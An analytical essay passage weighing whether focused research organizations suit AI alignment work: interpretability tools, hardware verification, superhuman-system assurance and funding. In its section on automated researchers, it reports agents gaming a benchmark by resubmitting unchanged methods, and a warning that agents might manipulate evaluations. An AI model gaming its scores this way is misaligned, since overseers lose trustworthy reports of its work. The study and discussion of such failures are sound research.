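Transluce is closer to an FRO because it builds open-source tools for others to use. In a 2024 letter, its founders described AI-driven technology for understanding AI systems. They planned to use it first to analyze open-weight models in public, so that outsiders could check the work, and later to help AI companies and governments improve their own assessments. The first tools worked on models ranging from Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, the founders were starting a broad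 program of research and auditing that didn't depend on finishing one specified tool.

Transluce also has a source of income that most FROs lack. According to the *AI Action Plan RFI*, it contracts with AI companies and governments to audit advanced systems. It therefore resembles the contract research firms that Eric Gilliam recommends, but it may have a conflict of interest when a client is the company whose system it examines. Releasing the tools openly should help, since others can use them to check Transluce's findings on models they can access.

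Sampura Research, founded by former Google researchers, has the most clearly defined product. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes its planned "judge," which would combine AI with human reviewers to help companies find weaknesses that a model could exploit. The AI might ask a person for help when it is unsure. Sampura also plans a leaderboard comparing its judge with AI-only systems and with human reviewers, which would let outsiders see whether the combination works better than either alone.

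The founders have raised $6.5 million and have pledges for another $4.2 million. This $10.7 million is about half the minimum budget of a typical FRO, but a judge made of software and human reviewers doesn't need a laboratory or new chips. If Sampura can build it for that amount, some alignment tools may need much less than the standard FRO budget. Transluce also makes it harder to argue for an interpretability FRO, because under Convergent's rule, anyone proposing a new organization would have to explain why Transluce couldn't build the same tool with more money.

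## Whether alignment tools suit the model

The lack of another supplier is only one of the conditions that a good FRO project has to meet. Somebody must also be able to specify the product in advance and build it on a finite budget. Many people must want it, and the target must hold still until the team has finished. Three alignment products do very differently on these conditions:

| Condition | Software for inspecting open-weight models | Hardware-enabled verification | A method that justifies confidence in a superhuman system |
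|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiable product | Holds | Holds for a few named claims | Fails |
| Finite budget | Holds for building, fails for upkeep | Holds for a prototype | Fails |
| Many users | Holds | Few installers, many beneficiaries | Few direct users, many beneficiaries |
| No other supplier | Mostly fails | Mostly holds | Holds, though several groups are trying |
| Stable target | Holds for basic functions | Holds in part | Fails |
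| **Verdict** | Pay existing suppliers first | Best fit, starting with a prototype | Wrong kind of organization |

### Software for inspecting open-weight models

This product would be easy to specify. For instance, a team could promise to record or change any internal number in a trillion-parameter model while at most doubling the model's running time. Students, academics, nonprofits and small companies could use the product.

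But others already supply much of it. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes two free tools for studying large open-weight models without owning the chips to run them. A researcher uses NNsight, a programming library, to specify which of the model's internal numbers to read or change. NDIF, a shared computing service, runs the experiment on a copy of the model it has already loaded, then returns the results. Because many researchers share that copy, none has to pay for all the chips. *eDIF* (2025) describes a similar service for Europe.

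Neuronpedia is an open-source website for exploring and steering the internals of AI models. Visitors can browse more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models. An attention head is a component that moves information between words in a text. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) released the software behind the site for other researchers and their AI agents to use.

A fixed sum would pay for the first version of an FRO's software, but the software would then need permanent maintainers, as Lean does. Decode's *Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more*, a fundraising page for the site and related tools, points out that new model architectures and other developments appear every month. Any of them may break code written for older models. The tools' basic functions have changed less. In 2024, NNsight let researchers read and alter a model's internal numbers, and Neuronpedia's engine offers the same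 two functions today.

A donor should therefore offer the money to NDIF or Decode before starting anything new. Both have working code, and $2 million a year would pay for eight more engineers at $250,000 each. An FRO would make sense if existing groups turned down a large, well-defined job, such as software for a model too big for any of their machines.

### Hardware-enabled verification

Companies have good reasons to build some of the verification hardware themselves. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, in which Ammann and Dalrymple suggest an FRO, notes that the same technology could protect a model's parameters from theft. Longview Philanthropy says that AI companies are hiring hardware security specialists. A chipmaker can sell its customers protection against theft, but few customers will pay extra to let a regulator check up on them, so the features for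 regulators are the most likely to need charitable or public money.

At least one company is working on verification anyway. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit verification equipment to two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each and test it against three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. An independent team will attack the equipment without showing Lucid its plan beforehand, and the results will be published whether or not the attacks succeed. This is a good way to test a device, though a test on two servers may not show how the equipment would perform in a data center with 100,000 chips.

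The team can specify the product only if they keep it narrow. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls for updatable checks. These are sensible for a device that may spend years in a data center, but a team can't design for the unknown requirements of future rules. A better specification would name two or three claims, the servers the device must work on, and the attacks it must survive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests starting from open designs for security chips and from security features that current AI chips already have, which would also help keep the cost down.

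Researchers also disagree about what to build. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a system that needs no new chips, because rival states have no reliable way to show that advanced chips are free of hidden flaws. Simple devices called network taps would copy the traffic on a data center's cables and compute a short fingerprint of it. The inspector would receive only the fingerprint, and the owner would keep the traffic. Later the inspector would pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to feed the matching data into an isolated computer, which would check the data against the fingerprints and report whether the work had followed the rules.

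The network-tap design depends on guards, cameras and inspections, which is consistent with Longview's doubt that hardware alone can keep out a determined state. If that doubt is right, a $30 million project built around a tamper-proof enclosure could solve the wrong problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes another scheme, which uses narrow-purpose hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked. It concludes that this kind of verification could be possible within a few years, given serious effort.

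An FRO couldn't deploy any of these designs by itself. A few chipmakers, cloud companies and governments would have to agree to install the hardware. The governments would also need a procedure for deciding what a failed check means, since a software bug or a cosmic ray can cause a mismatch that looks like cheating.

Verification is still the best fit of the three products if the FRO's job is to build a prototype and let others attack it. Longview had a similar idea and wanted working devices within two to three years. Because the best design is so uncertain, a donor could first spend $1–2 million on rough versions of the enclosure and the network taps, then fund a full team for whichever withstands attack better.

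### Confidence in a superhuman system

Nobody can say in advance what method would justify confidence in a superhuman system. A team building a microscope can test it on a sample, but this method would have to be convincing before any superhuman system existed to test it on. Discovering its flaws afterwards could be disastrous.

Resolution, a large nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, is working on this problem. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet of the research group Timaeus. They want principled reasons to expect that an AI system's good behavior in tests will carry over to situations nobody can control.

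One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure makes unsafe behavior acceptably rare given enough time and data. Mathematicians have such proofs for some learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It doesn't plan to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves.

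Even if this worked, people would still have to judge how much the remaining mismatch mattered. Reaching "enough confidence" couldn't serve as a milestone the way proving a theorem could. The budget is also open-ended, since Resolution wants $100–150 million to start and is preparing to raise at least ten times as much if the research goes well. An FRO could build a tool that helps with this research, but it is the wrong kind of organization for the whole problem.

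### Whether open tools are still missing

AI companies share some of their interpretability methods. Neuronpedia now hosts natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal numbers into words, and it has collaborated with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Some researchers still find the open tools inadequate. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), common techniques fail on models with more than 10 billion parameters because their inventors assumed a model would run on one chip. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) complain that anyone analyzing a circuit (a group of components that work together on a task) has to combine separate programs.

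These complaints are evidence that a gap remained two years after NNsight and NDIF appeared. But both papers introduce software to fill it, so their authors had a reason to make it look large, and the software itself narrows the gap. The first paper's claim that such work on large models is "effectively not possible" is too strong, because NDIF exists to make it possible.

Investors have also put $23 billion into 29 AI laboratories founded over two years, according to a report by The Economist cited in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). The average, nearly $800 million per laboratory, would fund more than 20 typical FROs. Fewer than 35 percent of the laboratories had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published code, which was often a research demonstration.

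The neolabs weaken the claim that investors won't pay for years of research without a product. They do much less to supply open tools, since 13 or 14 of them had published no code. Safe Superintelligence, one of the best funded, describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence." These companies also compete with any alignment FRO for engineers.

A donor could find out fairly cheaply whether the tools are missing. Two engineers could spend two months trying to repeat ten published small-model experiments on the largest open-weight models, using only existing software. At $250,000 a year each, their time would cost about $83,000, plus computing. An FRO would be hard to justify if they succeeded with nine of the ten. If most failed for the same reason, a new team would know what to build.

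### What automated researchers can do

The FRO model assumes that full-time engineering teams are scarce, but AI agents may be making them less so. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tries a similar approach on ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

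For each problem, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. After another copy of Claude approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five standard benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results before trying again.

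The score measured how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third would have an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of only 43 percent. They also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

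For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do it. On all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no clear difference.

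An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips they train models on. One researcher working the full eight hours would cost $1,200.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while six researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers' figure is an average of their ideas, which they couldn't test or revise. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human idea, which must therefore have closed more than half of the gap.

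Monitors also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that chance would raise its score. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might manipulate the evaluation itself.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap on the ten problems, close to the released model's 72 percent. But Sonnet had used the same kind of audit that produced this score to improve its data, so the result provides little evidence about problems the audit didn't cover.

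In all of these experiments, the agents had a measurable target because people had chosen the problems and checked the benchmarks beforehand. New or rare problems may have no benchmark. This limits the work agents can take over, but it also suggests a better project for an FRO, which is to build a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, as Chen and colleagues recommend. Human researchers and AI agents could both use the tool, though the team would have to keep replacing tests as models improved. A small new team would add little by training models to behave better, because companies already have many people doing that. Arb Research, which surveys the field, put the number at more than 500 in 2025.

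Checking the agents' work may become the main job for people. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* claims that agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but that verification hasn't kept up. Physical work, such as trying to drill into a verification device's enclosure, is also hard to hand over to agents, and somebody has to persuade chipmakers to use the design.

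An alignment FRO that builds software should probably have fewer than 20 people. Running one agent all year at $4 an hour would cost about $35,000, a tenth of a typical FRO's budget per employee. A team of ten with 100 agents would therefore cost about as much as a team of 20 with no agents, not counting chips. If the agents work well, a few people with an ordinary grant may be able to build some tools that once needed an FRO.

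### Access to closed models

Many of the most capable AI models are closed, and paying customers normally see their answers but not their internals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that research requiring frontier models and a lot of computing is often difficult for independent researchers. Resolution expects the problem to get worse. It thinks some of the best models will stay out of general use for long periods, and that companies may refuse to share them with groups that lack strong security. Even a company that wants to share a model may need someone else's permission.

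An outside team can get around part of this by building tools on open-weight models and giving them to the companies, which could run them on their own closed models without letting anyone else see the parameters. *NNsight and NDIF* separates the design of an experiment from the machines that run it, so a company could also accept experiments from outsiders and return only the results. The company would still have to cooperate, and the outsiders would have to trust the results it sent back.

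There is some evidence that lessons from small models carry over to larger ones. The training methods in Chen and colleagues' study still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had developed them on. Since the original models had about 2 to 7 billion parameters, even the larger ones were small by current standards.

Lack of access would do little harm to a project to build software for open-weight models, or to a verification team, which can develop its device on chips it buys. It is a much bigger problem for anyone trying to justify confidence in a superhuman system, because the evidence they most need would come from the newest closed models and how their developers trained them.

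### Five years from 2027

A five-year project that begins in 2027 will end in 2032. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within the next few years, and they describe their challenge as one for the next two or three. Chen and colleagues think automated training against known failures could become practical in the near term. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told WIRED that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity."

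These forecasts could easily be too early. Resolution is raising money for work it considers urgent, and Coxon's claim to speak for a consensus is hard to check. Resolution isn't confident that automated alignment research will work in time. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an AI works on something for days, because each experiment would take much longer.

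A donor can allow for this uncertainty without deciding who is right. Suppose progress in AI has a 20 percent chance each year of making a planned tool useless. A tool that takes two years to build has a 64 percent chance of still being useful when it is ready, and one that takes five years has a 33 percent chance. If progress is slow, the two-year tool gets three more years of use than the five-year one.

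Interpretability methods have also changed quickly. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes an approach called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers use light tools on specific safety problems rather than trying to explain everything a model does. For example, they use a probe to look for signs of a single concept in the model's internal numbers. The review still lists full reverse-engineering as an active field, and Arb Research, which wrote it, spent only about two hours on each entry. Neuronpedia featured two new methods in 2026, natural language autoencoders in May and the Jacobian lens in July.

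An FRO that promised in 2024 to build the best software for one of the older methods might now be halfway through a product that fewer people want. It would have been safer to promise software that made a model's internal numbers easy to read and change, whatever method researchers preferred. A fixed goal is a bigger handicap in alignment than in brain mapping, where the brain stays the same. Alignment FROs should probably last two or three years and release something useful in the first year.

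### A large nonprofit or many small grants

Resolution is designed for a problem that nobody knows how to solve. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, divided among research directors who choose their own approaches and hire their own teams. The founders accept that every approach could fail. If six approaches each had a 15 percent chance of success and the chances were independent, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least one succeeded. The true figure would be lower, because the approaches all rely on similar AI agents and could fail for the same reasons. Still, Resolution can move its people away from an idea that isn't working, which is much harder for an organization set up to build one product.

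Resolution's founders also argue that size has practical advantages. Several teams can share the cost of the security they may need to get access to frontier models. Researchers in one organization can also exchange ideas every day. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, separate groups that compare notes every six months would have only a few exchanges before then. The founders admit that Resolution may take experienced researchers from smaller groups, and it doesn't plan to train people who need much supervision. It also has no single product that donors could use to judge it.

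The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, instead spreads its money across many projects. It typically gives each one between £50,000 and £1 million, sometimes with computing and expert advice, in subjects from cryptography to economics. OpenAI, which contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), put the fund's total at more than £27 million. At that exchange rate, the fund is worth about $36 million, roughly the cost of one FRO. At its typical grant sizes, it could support between 27 and 540 projects.

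Small grants suit early ideas but are a poor way to build a complicated device. The largest grant would pay for less than four person-years at a typical FRO's costs, so no single grant could fund a working verification chip. A grant that size could pay for a proof, an attack on someone else's chip or, with help from AI agents, some useful software. Irving's team ran the Alignment Project before he helped found Resolution, so its founders know the limits of small grants. They still plan to encourage donors to support smaller groups.

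Finding founders may be a bigger obstacle to a verification FRO than money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving write that they expect to direct around $1 billion from their main donor to AI work in 2026, but that many critical gaps still attract no good applications. Finding people to fill those gaps, they report, takes far more staff time per dollar than their other grantmaking. Longview was looking for founders with industry experience in designing, manufacturing and securing hardware. Such people already have well-paid jobs, so a donor who wants a verification FRO may have to spend the first few months recruiting.
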